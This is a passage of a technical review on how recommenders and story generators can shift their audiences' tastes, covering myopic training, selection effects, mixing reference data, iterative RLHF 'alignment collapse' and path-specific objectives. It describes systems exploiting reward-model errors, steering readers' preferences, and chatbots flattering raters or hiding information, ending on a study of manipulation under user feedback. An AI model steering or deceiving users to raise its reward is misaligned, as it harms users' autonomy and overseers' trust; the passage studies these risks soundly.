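Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper replaces the random recommender with an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing. A policy then influences people if their preferences develop differently than they would have under inaction, which is close to comparing taste with native taste. The paper also proves a general version of what happened in the political simulation. It considers a person who can have one of two sets of preferences, and a system that can switch them permanently from the first to the second. If the average reward after the switch is higher than any policy can achieve without it, then maximising total reward over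 a long enough period always leads to the switch, because any reward given up to make the switch is given up only once, while the gain recurs in every later round.

Kanwal and Tran distinguish between short-term wants, goals, identity and values, each of which an AI system might change. A penalty based on clicks could miss a slow change in values while penalising a passing enthusiasm for horror.

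### How selection brings the incentive back

A developer could instead use myopic training, which removes the reward for later responses. Krueger and colleagues found that this can fail if the developer also selects among several training runs. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

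One test is a simple game in which a learner can invest in every round. Investing lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner that never invests averages −0.5 per round, while one that always invests averages 0. A myopic learner optimizes only the current round's reward, so it should never invest.

The standard myopic learners almost never invested without selection, but often did in large populations with selection. A learner that happens to invest has a higher score when the interval ends, so the procedure copies it whether or not any learner looks ahead.

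One myopic method, Q-learning with no weight on future rewards, invested even without selection. In three of five runs, its learners kept investing 80% to 90% of the time. A learner that invests now has usually invested in the previous round too, so it attributes the earlier investment's benefit to the current one. A generator could make the same error. If it has written cliffhangers for a month, its readers may have grown to like them, and the enthusiasm created by the earlier cliffhangers will appear in the logs as a response to the latest one.

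Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them and became more or less loyal depending on how well it suited them. They trained 20 recommenders at a time, selecting the most accurate every ten steps, and repeated the experiment 20 times. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. It increased this change only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy and reduced it among less accurate ones. As in the political simulation, the researchers had built users' susceptibility into the environment.

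Developers of generators make a similar selection when they run several versions for a month and keep the one with the best retention. If each version keeps the same group of readers throughout, a version that happens to give its readers a taste for its own style can win, even if its training rewarded only immediate responses. The versions don't need to differ in their training. Herlihy and colleagues note that a designer can change a generative system through its system message or a few examples, and that staff without technical skills can do this too. Choosing between two system messages by monthly retention would also favor one that gave readers a taste for the style it produced.

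Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investment benefits the next learner there. A story site could do the equivalent by reassigning readers to different versions every day. Context swapping greatly reduced investing in the simple tests, though small populations with very frequent selection still invested up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the news simulation, where users' tastes changed, so there is little reason to rely on it for a generator.

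Later work has tried to keep training myopic without giving up all foresight. *MONA* (2025) adds an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects to the immediate reward. Training then gives the system no incentive to pursue a long-term plan whose value the overseer can't see. For a generator, the effect on the audience would depend largely on how the overseer forms these estimates. If a developer based them on which stories had produced the most loyal readers in the past, the estimates could again reward the generator for changing readers' tastes.

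## How much independent taste or outside content is enough

The first two views of retraining describe the same procedure but predict opposite results. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, the scores recover the order of people's preferences even when feedback is strong, while in Wei and colleagues' model a head start can reverse a preference.

Most of this disagreement comes from what each model assumes about the audience's original taste. Hardt's model adds the stable signal $a f^*$ at full strength in every round. In the model of Wei and colleagues, the original taste enters only at the start, and each round of exposure weakens it. Without a stable signal ($a=0$, with $b=1$ and no penalty), Hardt's update becomes $f_{t+1}=f_t$, which is lock-in. Giving readers in Wei and colleagues' model a lasting native taste makes tracking possible.

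### A pull back to native taste

In the two-style example, readers natively lean towards style A by $d_0=0.1$, but the first version of the generator writes A only 20% of the time. The following extension is this reference's own and comes from neither paper. In each round, readers' lean $m$ also moves back towards $d_0$ at a rate $\kappa$, perhaps because they read other books:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\rho-\kappa)\,m_t + \rho\,(2p_{t+1}-1) + \kappa\,d_0,$$

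where $p$ is A's share of the output. If the site publishes almost nothing but B, then $2p-1$ is close to $-1$ and the lean settles near $(\kappa d_0-\rho)/(\kappa+\rho)$. This is positive when $\kappa d_0>\rho$. Readers then favour A even after a long diet of B, so A's share grows whenever the generator still writes any A at all. Lock-in on B is impossible.

| $\kappa$ | $\rho$ | What happens to style A | Where the lean ends |
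|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | peaks at 29%, then vanishes | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | passes half after 19 rounds and wins | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.2 | peaks at 22%, below 1% by round 10 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | peaks at 22%, below 1% by round 16 | −0.34 |

With $\kappa=0.3$ and $\rho=0.02$, the generator tracks native taste, though readers end up liking A somewhat more than they did before. With $\rho=0.2$, the outcome still depends on the starting point, and A wins only if the first version writes it in more than about 38% of stories. In the last row, readers end up picking B only 58 times in 100, but the site publishes only B. A stronger pull couldn't guarantee a different result, because that would require $\kappa$ above 2, and readers would then overshoot their native taste in every round.

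If the output stopped changing, native taste would make up a share $\kappa/(\kappa+\rho)$ of readers' eventual taste. This share must exceed $1/(1+d_0)$ to rule out lock-in on B, so slight preferences are much harder to protect than strong ones. The threshold is 91% for a lean of $d_0 = 0.1$ and 67% for a lean of $d_0 = 0.5$.

Hardt's predictor needs far less independent taste, and recovers the right order even when the stable signal has a weight of only 10%. The assumption about taste determines whether tracking is possible, but the amount of independent taste required depends on what the developer trains. A predictor turns a slight preference into a slight difference in scores, while imitation turns it into a site with a single style, and exposure to that style then has the strongest possible influence on readers.

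The 91% requirement is enough for every possible starting point, but a particular one may need less. With $\rho=0.02$ and A starting at 20%, a pull of 0.1 is enough for A to win, but a pull of 0.05 isn't. A site could estimate $\kappa$ by testing the taste of readers who stop using it. At $\kappa=0.3$, about half of any change in their taste would fade in two rounds.

### Fresh text when nobody selects

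A developer can't choose $\kappa$ but can choose how much outside content to train on. Hardt analyses the simplest case, a language model that trains on a mixture of its own unselected output and text from a fixed source. If generated text makes up a share $\eta_t$ of the mixture in round $t$ and the model fits the mixture perfectly, that round multiplies the model's distance from the source by $\eta_t$. The model converges to the source exactly when the source shares $1-\eta_t$ add up to infinity, or when some round uses only source text.

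Fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, even though they shrink towards zero. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast to meet it, so half of the first model's error never goes away.

How much fresh data is enough also depends on whether the developer discards old data. Suppose 10% of each round's new data is fresh. If the developer trains only on the new data, the error after $t$ rounds is $0.9^t$ of what it was, which is 12% after 20 rounds. If the developer instead adds the new data to a pool without deleting anything, the error falls only roughly in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$. About three-quarters of it remains after 20 rounds, and each further halving multiplies the total number of rounds needed by about a thousand. Progress slows because each addition is a smaller share of the pool than the one before.

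When readers select the outputs that enter the pool, their picks also make up a shrinking share of it. If readers' tastes are fixed, the pool therefore approaches the same equilibrium as the constant mixture, but more slowly. If tastes drift, the delay gives exposure more time to weaken a preference, so a developer who keeps everything in the pool as a precaution might make lock-in more likely.

### Mixed data with fixed tastes

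Once readers select, a generator that matches its human-written reference data no longer stays there, because readers like some of those stories better than others. Ferbach and colleagues show that if the first model matches the reference data, the average weight $e^r$ later exceeds its starting value by at least

$$\eta(1-\eta)^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\text{Var}_{\text{ref}}(e^r)}{e^{r_*}}.$$

This guaranteed gain is largest at $\eta=1/3$ and is zero at $\eta=1$, even though training entirely on picks eventually brings the highest reward. It is a loose lower bound, so a developer can't use it to find the mixture readers would like best.

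They also limit how far the output can move. Selection multiplies a story's probability by at most $K$. So if $\eta<1/K$, no story can become more than $(1-\eta)/(1-K\eta)$ times as common as it is in the reference data. With two drafts and a quarter of the training data coming from picks, the limit is 1.5 times.

In the CIFAR-10 test that rewarded the classifier's confidence, Ferbach and colleagues also tried $\eta=1/3$. The classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose before levelling off. If each pick came from 20 drafts, in line with the share of images the team kept, the guarantee would have required $\eta$ below 0.05, so the loop stayed stable at a higher $\eta$ than the guarantee covers.

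A limit on movement doesn't prove that the loop settles. For readers whose choices vary around a common, fixed taste, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single equilibrium from every start if $\eta<1/K$, where $\eta$ is the share of picks in the training data and $K$ is the finite number of drafts readers choose from. This holds however sharp the readers' choices are. Picks can therefore make up almost half of the training data when readers choose between two drafts, and almost a quarter when they choose among four. Zhao and colleagues leave the question open for larger shares.

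With unlimited drafts, by contrast, almost any positive share of reference data is enough if the data include some of the best-liked stories. The finite-$K$ condition is therefore probably too strict, since it would be odd for the requirement to grow stricter with every extra draft and then nearly vanish in the limit. A calculation with two styles, A and B, and two drafts supports this. If a share $p$ of drafts are in style A and readers pick A over B with probability $s$, the share of A among their picks is $2sp+(1-2s)p^2$. When the developer mixes these picks with any positive amount of reference data containing both styles, only one value of $p$ stays the same after retraining, and the loop always converges to it.

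Reference data also make the outcome less sensitive to small errors in measuring taste. In the earlier example, swapping the nearly equal rewards of weddings and reunions replaced every story on the site. Zhao and colleagues' bound implies that with two drafts and $\eta=0.25$, the same swap would change at most 0.5% of the output.

### Mixed data when taste drifts

If readers' taste follows the output, reference data have to dampen the drift in taste as well as the effect of selection. Wei and colleagues prove that the generator and its readers reach a single equilibrium from every start if

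$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

Here $L_p$ bounds how strongly the picks respond to a change in the output, and $L_w$ how strongly they respond to a change in taste. These bounds grow so fast with $\tau$ that the condition has little practical use. At $\tau=1$, $\eta$ must be below about 0.003, so more than about 99.7% of the training data must come from outside. At $\tau=5$, $\eta$ must be below about $10^{-10}$, or one generated image per ten billion training images.

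Wei and colleagues ran their experiments with $\tau=5$ and $\eta$ up to 1. At $\eta=0.1$, about a billion times the limit, the ten classes stayed close to equal for 20 rounds, whether the simulated audience first wanted airplanes or cats. The researchers take this as support for a single equilibrium. But taste drifted so slowly that one audience still wanted airplanes at the end and the other still wanted cats. The runs show that outside images stabilised the output, but not whether the two audiences would ever have come to want the same thing.

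Simple dilution explains much of the stability. At $\tau=5$, an audience that wants airplanes picks them nearly every time when it has many images to choose from. The airplanes in the training data are then the picked images, which make up a share $\eta$ of the total, plus a tenth of the reference data.

| $\eta$ | Airplanes expected from dilution | What the runs showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 82% | slightly less concentrated than with no reference data |
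| 0.5 | 55% | about 50% airplanes |
| 0.2 | 28% | every other class above 8% |
| 0.1 | 19% | close to equal classes |

The two-style example gives a better idea of how much outside content drifting taste requires. Suppose half of the reference stories are in each style, readers have no native taste to return to, and the number of drafts is unlimited. If A's share of the output is above one half by a small amount $u$, readers come to lean towards A by $2u$. Its share of their picks is then above one half by $(1+\tau/2)u$, and mixing in the reference data multiplies this excess by $\eta$. The excess therefore dies out if

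$$\eta<\frac{1}{1+\tau/2}.$$

At $\tau=1$, the starting point no longer affects the final outcome once a third of the training data comes from outside. At $\tau=5$, the required share is 71%. These shares are substantial, but far smaller than those the general condition requires. The exposure rate $\rho$ appears in neither condition because slow drift reaches the same equilibria, only later.

Independent taste reduces the need for outside content. If native taste makes up 60% of readers' eventual taste and favours neither style, exposure produces a lean of only $0.8u$. At $\tau=5$, the share of training data that has to come from outside then falls from 71% to 50%.

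### A single equilibrium may still be the wrong one

Reference data pull the generator towards the reference library, which may not match readers' native taste. Suppose 80% of the library is in style B, half of each round's training data comes from the library, and $\tau=1$. If readers' taste follows the output with no pull back towards their native taste, the loop ends with A in about 14% of stories whatever the first version wrote, so this isn't lock-in. It isn't tracking either, because readers who natively leaned slightly towards A end up picking B 67 times in 100.

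Outside content also hinders tracking when taste never changes. If the same readers keep their native preference for A, the generator still writes A only 22% of the time, barely more often than A appears in the library. Without outside content, it would eventually have written almost nothing but A. A developer who adds enough outside content to prevent lock-in therefore largely decides what the site publishes by choosing the library.

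Wei and colleagues make that choice explicit by asking which reference data would keep certain protected classes above a minimum share at the lowest cost. To avoid computing the equilibrium, they assume the worst case, in which readers never pick a protected class. The reference data alone must then supply the minimum. If four classes each need 8%, reference data must make up at least 32% of the training data, so $\eta$ can't exceed 0.68.

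In their CIFAR-10 test, the audience wanted airplanes, and the protected classes were frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The team set the cost of each outside image of these classes at 25 to 30 units, compared with 1 for an airplane or an automobile. After 20 rounds, the protected classes had these shares:

| Reference data | $\eta$ | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
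| Equal classes | 0.5 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Equal classes | 0.2 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed data kept all four protected classes above 8% and cost a third less than the equal mixture that also succeeded. The equal mixture at $\eta=0.5$ cost slightly less than the designed data but failed for every protected class. But the designed data save money by leaving classes out. They contain the four protected classes in equal amounts, a few automobiles, and no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Those last four classes have no outside supply, and an audience that wants airplanes will rarely pick them. A site that protected poetry and tragedy in this way could still lose comedy because nobody listed it. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to filter out specific content.

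The guarantee also requires the model to fit its training data exactly, which GPT-2 did not do in the text version. It reached only about 37.5% of the predicted share of world news, so the team aimed for 40% to get 15%. Even with 90% reference data, the share was 14.04%. An equal mixture ($\eta=0.5$) reached 12.11% at well under half the cost.

### When the outside content imitates the generator

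All these results assume that the reference data is independent of the generator. But people who write stories may use the generator, or read its output and pick up its style. If a share $c$ of the supposedly outside text reproduces the generator's current mix of styles, the effective share of outside text falls from $1-\eta$ to $(1-\eta)(1-c)$.

In Hardt's loop without selection, a constant level of contamination only slows convergence. With 10% fresh text, half of it contaminated, each round removes 5% of the error instead of 10%. Growing contamination can make some of the error permanent. Suppose the developer adds 10% new "human" text every round, all of it clean at first, and the clean part then shrinks by a tenth each round. The clean shares are 10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on, which add up to only 100% over all rounds, so about 36% of the first model's error never disappears.

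Some reference data is already contaminated. Ferbach and colleagues noted in 2024 that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, contained generated images, and that the LAION-Aesthetics datasets include generated images selected by a reward model trained on ratings from a mostly Western and not very diverse group. Reference data of this kind already reflects selection by a different audience.

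Text by human authors can change too. Wei and colleagues cite *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), by Abdulhai and colleagues, as evidence that help from a language model systematically alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write. They also cite Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024) as evidence that such help makes people's creative work more alike. Both findings concern people who use a model, so to estimate $c$ for a story site, a developer would also have to know how many of its outside authors use one and how closely those authors' stories resemble the output of the site's own generator.

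Authors who never use a generator could still pass on its influence. If readers have come to prefer tragedies because a site published so many, authors who write for those readers have a reason to write more tragedies. Software that detects generated text wouldn't flag these stories, and the developer would count them as new evidence of what people write without the model.

An archive from before the generator's release avoids this problem, and the developer can use it in every round. A reward model frozen before the release would serve a similar purpose. But tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the generator, and the archive would keep moving the generator back towards what people wrote before it existed.

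## Whether looking ahead corrects a generator or teaches it to steer

Kasirzadeh and Evans blame user tampering on foresight, because a system rewarded for later responses can gain by changing the people who give them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, blame a different failure on a lack of foresight. They study developers who repeatedly train a generator against a reward model, then retrain the reward model on judgements of the generator's latest output. They argue that the generator goes wrong because training ignores how its output will change the next reward model.

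### A reward model that follows the generator

Gauthier and colleagues treat this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The generator, with parameters $\theta$, leads, and the reward model, with parameters $\omega$, follows. Let $J(\theta,\omega)$ be the average score of the generator's stories, minus the usual penalty for departing from the starting model. Let $L(\theta,\omega)$ be the reward model's average error on those stories, and $\omega^*(\theta)$ the parameters that minimise it. A generator with full foresight would maximise $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\omega^*(\theta))$. By the chain rule,

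$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\omega}\,\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Standard training uses only the ordinary policy gradient, which measures how a change in the stories would change their scores if the reward model stayed the same. The steering term measures how that change would affect the scores by altering the next reward model.

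To find $d\omega^*/d\theta$, start from the fact that $\partial L/\partial\omega=0$ at the best fit, whatever $\theta$ is. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$L_{\omega\omega}\frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}+L_{\omega\theta}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\omega^*}{d\theta}=-L_{\omega\omega}^{-1}L_{\omega\theta},$$

where the subscripts mark second derivatives. The step requires $L$ to be strongly convex in $\omega$.

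Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full gradient is the same as ordinary training with a modified reward for each story. This "effective reward" is the story's current score plus a bonus. The bonus is the rate at which the average score of the generator's output would rise if the reward model's training gave that story more weight. If the reward model minimises squared error against a true judgement $U(x)$, the bonus is $U(x)-r(x)$ multiplied by another factor, where $r(x)$ is the current score. That factor is never negative in the simplified version that they use in practice, so the bonus lowers the reward for stories that the reward model overrates and raises it for those it underrates.

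Ordinary training lacks the correction that looking ahead can provide. The reward model's score for a story is the true judgement plus an error, and following the ordinary gradient raises both, so the generator moves towards stories that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct the scores of those stories, but by then the generator has moved on to exploit errors in the scores of other stories, of a kind rare in the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

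An invented example shows the correction on the style dial, with a fixed judge in place of the readers. The judge always likes an intensity of 0.3 best, so $U(\theta)=-(\theta-0.3)^2/2$. The reward model's score, $k+0.2\,\theta$, wrongly rises with intensity, and retraining can change only the constant $k$. After each retraining, the latest stories get exactly the right score, but the slope is still wrong. The ordinary gradient is always 0.2, so the generator climbs to an intensity of 1, where the true judgement is −0.245, down from 0 at an intensity of 0.3.

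With foresight, training also accounts for the next constant, which will be $k=U(\theta)-0.2\,\theta$. The steering term is the derivative of this constant, $U'(\theta)-0.2$. Adding the ordinary gradient of 0.2 gives $U'(\theta)$, the slope of the true judgement, and the generator stops at 0.3.

The cancellation is exact because the free constant makes the average score equal the average true judgement on the generator's own stories. This holds for any reward model that has a free constant and minimises squared error without regularisation, even if its other assumptions are wrong. Most developers train reward models on pairwise comparisons, which show only differences between scores, so the guarantee doesn't apply to those models.

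### Testing the correction

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization, adds an estimate of the steering term to each output's reward. Calculating the exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model, so Gauthier and colleagues use a simplified version. This version still requires the true judgement of every candidate output, which developers rarely have. A second version, lookahead, estimates the correction from two successive reward models. If a story's score has just risen, lookahead treats the story as underrated and adds a bonus.

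In a numerical test, the generator chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true judgement peaked at a known location. The reward model was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training moved towards the peak at first but never settled there, while training with the simplified correction reached it. The result held over five random seeds. The convexity assumption failed at all 81 points where the team checked it, but the simplified correction pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula.

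Simpler remedies also worked. Widening the layers to 256 units largely prevented the collapse, and so did training the reward model on every past sample instead of the latest 50. Training it on the latest 500 didn't reliably help. The lack of foresight therefore did the most damage when the reward model was too small to represent the true judgement or was trained on too few past samples.

The team also ran the loop with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the team trained it to imitate the one whose score, including any correction, was highest. In place of human judges, a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B compared the selected answer with one of its own, and the team retrained the last layer of the reward model on that preference. Afterwards, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained models' answers to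 the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | First won | Second won | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified correction against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Simplified correction against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

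All three models scored about 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the corrections didn't noticeably damage other abilities.

In the first comparison, some of the simplified correction's gain may come from extra information rather than foresight. It used the frozen judge's evaluations of all eight candidates, while ordinary training used only the evaluation of the selected answer. Lookahead didn't have this advantage, and its lead was narrow (one-sided p = 0.029). The team also trained with a single random seed, so the p-value accounts for chance differences between questions but not between training runs.

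The frozen judge's "true" judgement also measured only the probability it assigned to an answer, which is very different from the answer's truthfulness. Because the judge was frozen, the experiment couldn't show what foresight does when the generator can change its judge.

### Replacing the reward model with readers

Suppose now that readers follow the generator, as they did in the original style dial. Their taste is $z=(1-\varepsilon)z_0+\varepsilon\theta$, and the reward is $-(\theta-z)^2/2+cz$. The full gradient splits in the same way:

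$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \underbrace{-(\theta-z)}_{\text{fit to current taste}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon\,(c+\theta-z)}_{\text{effect through changed taste}}.$$

At native taste, $\theta=z=z_0$, so the first part of the gradient is zero and the second is $c\varepsilon$. With $c=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the gradient is 0.05, even though the stories already match what readers want. Following the gradient takes the generator from 0.3 to 0.5.

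The steering term has the same form whether a reward model or an audience responds to the generator. If the true judgement is fixed, the term favours outputs that the reward model has underrated. But an audience's judgement can change, so the term can favour outputs that change it.

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) draw a similar distinction for any system that learns its reward while pursuing it. Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't alter. The paper calls this kind of learning process "uninfluenceable". But if the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can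 secure the easier goal by asking the mother.

They also show that checking the average outcome isn't enough. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded when the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is still one half, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. A site that monitors only its readers' average taste could miss a similar swap between groups of readers.

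Foresight about readers can also prevent harm. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, clickbait gets the best immediate response but makes users lose trust in later recommendations. A system that counts only the immediate response always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Foresight helps here because the harm eventually lowers the reward. If a change in taste raises the reward, foresight encourages the system to cause it, even if readers would originally have objected.

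### When both respond

On most sites that use a reward model, the generator's output changes both the next reward model and the readers whose responses train it. $L$ then depends on readers' taste as well as on the stories, so the derivative $d\omega^*/d\theta$ gains another term, which measures how changed readers would change the next reward model.

The two invented examples can be combined. The reward model again has a fixed slope of 0.2 and a constant that retraining can adjust, but it now learns from readers whose taste moves with $\varepsilon=0.5$:

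| What training looks ahead to | Final intensity | Readers' taste | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| the next reward model, with taste held fixed | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| the next reward model and the readers' change of taste | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.035 |

The generator with no foresight changes taste the most, because it follows the reward model's error and readers adapt to the result. Training with full foresight removes the error but teaches the generator to steer readers. The generator tracks readers' native taste only when training accounts for its future effect on the reward model and ignores its effect on readers.

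Developers may find it hard to tell whether lookahead is correcting the generator or teaching it to steer readers. The lookahead version of the remedy adds a bonus based on how a story's score changes between two reward models. If tragedies score higher in the second model because the first underrated them, the bonus corrects an error. But their score may also rise because readers have seen many tragedies and grown to like them. Lookahead adds a bonus in that case too, so the generator writes even more tragedies and readers' tastes shift faster. Gauthier and colleagues don't face this problem because the true judgement in their setup never changes.

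### By whose taste to judge the result

The style dial's reward rises from 0.030 to 0.035 when the generator steers, but the two figures come from readers with different tastes. When the same readers compare two styles, the term $cz$ adds the same amount to both, so they prefer the style closer to their taste. Readers with the native taste of 0.3 prefer the old style, with an intensity of 0.3, to the new one, with an intensity of 0.5. Readers whose taste has moved to 0.4 like both equally.

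At $\varepsilon=0.6$, the changed readers prefer the new style. With weaker influence, at $\varepsilon=0.25$, the optimal intensity is 0.34 and taste moves to 0.31, so even the changed readers would prefer the old style. The steered version still gets slightly more response because the changed readers engage more with everything. A higher total response therefore doesn't show that anyone is better off.

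Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives for a system whose users' preferences can change. In the table, "taste" stands for their broader idea of a cognitive state, which includes beliefs and emotions.

| Taste that judges the outcome | What the objective rewards | Why it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Current taste at each moment | the best total response over time | pays for changing taste if later responses improve enough |
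| Final taste | whatever people approve of at the end | ignores earlier objections and pays for winning people over |
| Initial taste | what people wanted at the start | can hold people to wishes they would have outgrown |
| Taste as it would have developed without the system | what people would have come to want anyway | rules out helping people improve on that development, and can still reward unwanted influence |
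| Current taste, with any influence on taste forbidden | the best response among policies that leave taste alone | often permits only doing nothing |
| Current taste, counting only the immediate response | the best response now | misses later costs and makes the system less capable |
| One taste chosen as correct | what that taste approves of | someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead people away from it |
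| Every taste a person could come to have | only what all of them rate at least as highly as doing nothing | often permits only doing nothing |

Common training methods resemble several of these objectives. Reinforcement learning scores a recommender by its total clicks, and each click reflects the user's taste at that moment, so this is close to judging by current taste. Raters compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, which is closer to judging by final taste. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this can reward the chatbot for flattering raters or hiding information from them.

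Judging a system by a person's initial taste seems safer because the system can't alter that standard by changing the person, but it may still have to change the person to satisfy that taste. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that maximises his initial wishes encourages him to become one. He hates life as a poet and rates every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps pushing him because his earlier self would have approved.

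Updating the initial taste from time to time does not necessarily solve the problem either. In another of their examples, a man who has come to believe conspiracy theories wants to see more of them, so each time the system surveys his wishes again, it has reason to keep showing them to him.

These examples are tiny models with invented numbers, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often. The problem arises even when the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, so better data about readers wouldn't settle which of their tastes should count.

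### Removing the credit for changed taste

A developer who can't say which taste is best can still try to remove the generator's incentive to change the audience's taste. Myopic training does this by ignoring later responses. On the dial, that removes $c\varepsilon$, but it also removes any warning about clickbait. Errors like those in the first row of the combined example remain unless training separately accounts for the next reward model. Earlier experiments showed that selecting among several versions can restore the incentive.

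*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* offers a more selective method. The method applies to "delicate" parts of the world, where designers can't easily specify a good outcome and a system could easily exploit what they do specify. A reader's taste is one example. Training evaluates a story using the taste the reader would have had after a default action, instead of the taste the story would produce. Later responses still count, but only to the extent that the story affects them in other ways, such as by setting up a sequel.

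On the dial, this means maximising $-(\theta-\bar z)^2/2+c\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is taste under the default. Since $\bar z$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, the generator is no longer rewarded for moving taste, and the best intensity is $\bar z$. The outcome also depends on the choice of default. If the default is to show readers nothing, $\bar z$ is native taste and the generator tracks it. If the default is to keep publishing the current version, the method reproduces plain retraining, including its lock-in at $\varepsilon=1$.

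The method has two further limits, the first of which is practical. Experiments generally can't measure the quantity it needs, except for effects one step ahead. A site would have to observe how readers respond after reading tonight's story while their taste developed as if they had read something else. So the developer has to simulate this with a model of readers and trust the model's assumptions.

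Second, a generator with no incentive to change taste may still change it as a side effect. The method is safe only if taste is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. The paper suggests that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are exposed to many competing influences. A reader who gets nearly all their fiction from one generator has fewer such influences. In the two-style example, plain imitation reversed readers' preference without any incentive to do so, and a path-specific objective would not prevent that.

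### Rewarding the generator by an earlier taste

Another way to remove the incentive is to model readers' taste before the generator has influenced it, then reward the generator for the responses this model predicts. The generator then can't raise its reward by changing readers, because the reward no longer depends on their actual responses. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this the most promising of the remedies for reward tampering that might also work for user tampering.

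Their objection is that such a model becomes outdated when taste changes for ordinary reasons. If a reader develops an interest in politics on their own and starts clicking on the occasional political article, a system that relies on the old model will keep recommending few such articles. To fix this, the developer would have to simulate how taste changes naturally, and could not use the reader's actual behaviour to do so because the system may have influenced it. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit the 2022 work on penalising preference shifts with some progress, but consider the problem unsolved.

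One remedy is to refit the model regularly. Between refits, the generator gains nothing by changing readers' taste, as long as training doesn't count rewards beyond the next refit. But each refit matches the model to whatever taste readers have by then, including any taste the generator gave them. Refitting in every round is ordinary retraining, which can track native taste or lock in a different one.

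Keeping all past responses only delays the problem, because the model then adapts just as slowly to real changes in the audience's interests as to changes the generator caused.

A frozen model also becomes less accurate for the reason Gauthier and colleagues identify. As the generator improves, it writes stories unlike those the model learned from and exploits the model's errors on them. Correcting those errors requires new judgements of new stories, but the tastes of the site's regular readers may have changed by then.

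A site could collect these judgements from a panel of people who have never used the generator. Retraining the reward model on their responses would correct its errors. If each new panel came from the same unexposed population, its members' taste would also reflect ordinary changes in the world. The generator couldn't increase its reward by changing its regular readers, because their responses wouldn't train the reward model. This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable learning.

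The method works better for shared tastes than for personal ones. A panel can show that interest in politics has risen in general, but not whether a particular reader has become more interested. Each story that panel members judge also exposes them to the generator, so the site would need new people regularly. If the generator became popular enough to influence other writers, even people who had never used it might have acquired a taste for its style.

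## How far audiences move, in experiments and in deployed systems

The expense of steadily recruiting unexposed panel members would be hard to justify if generators barely change the people who use them. There is fairly good evidence that generators exploit responses people already have, but much less that they change people's taste, partly because the main experiments with language models used simulated audiences that mostly couldn't change.

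### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. In each round, the chatbot held a batch of conversations, and a second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with the new version.

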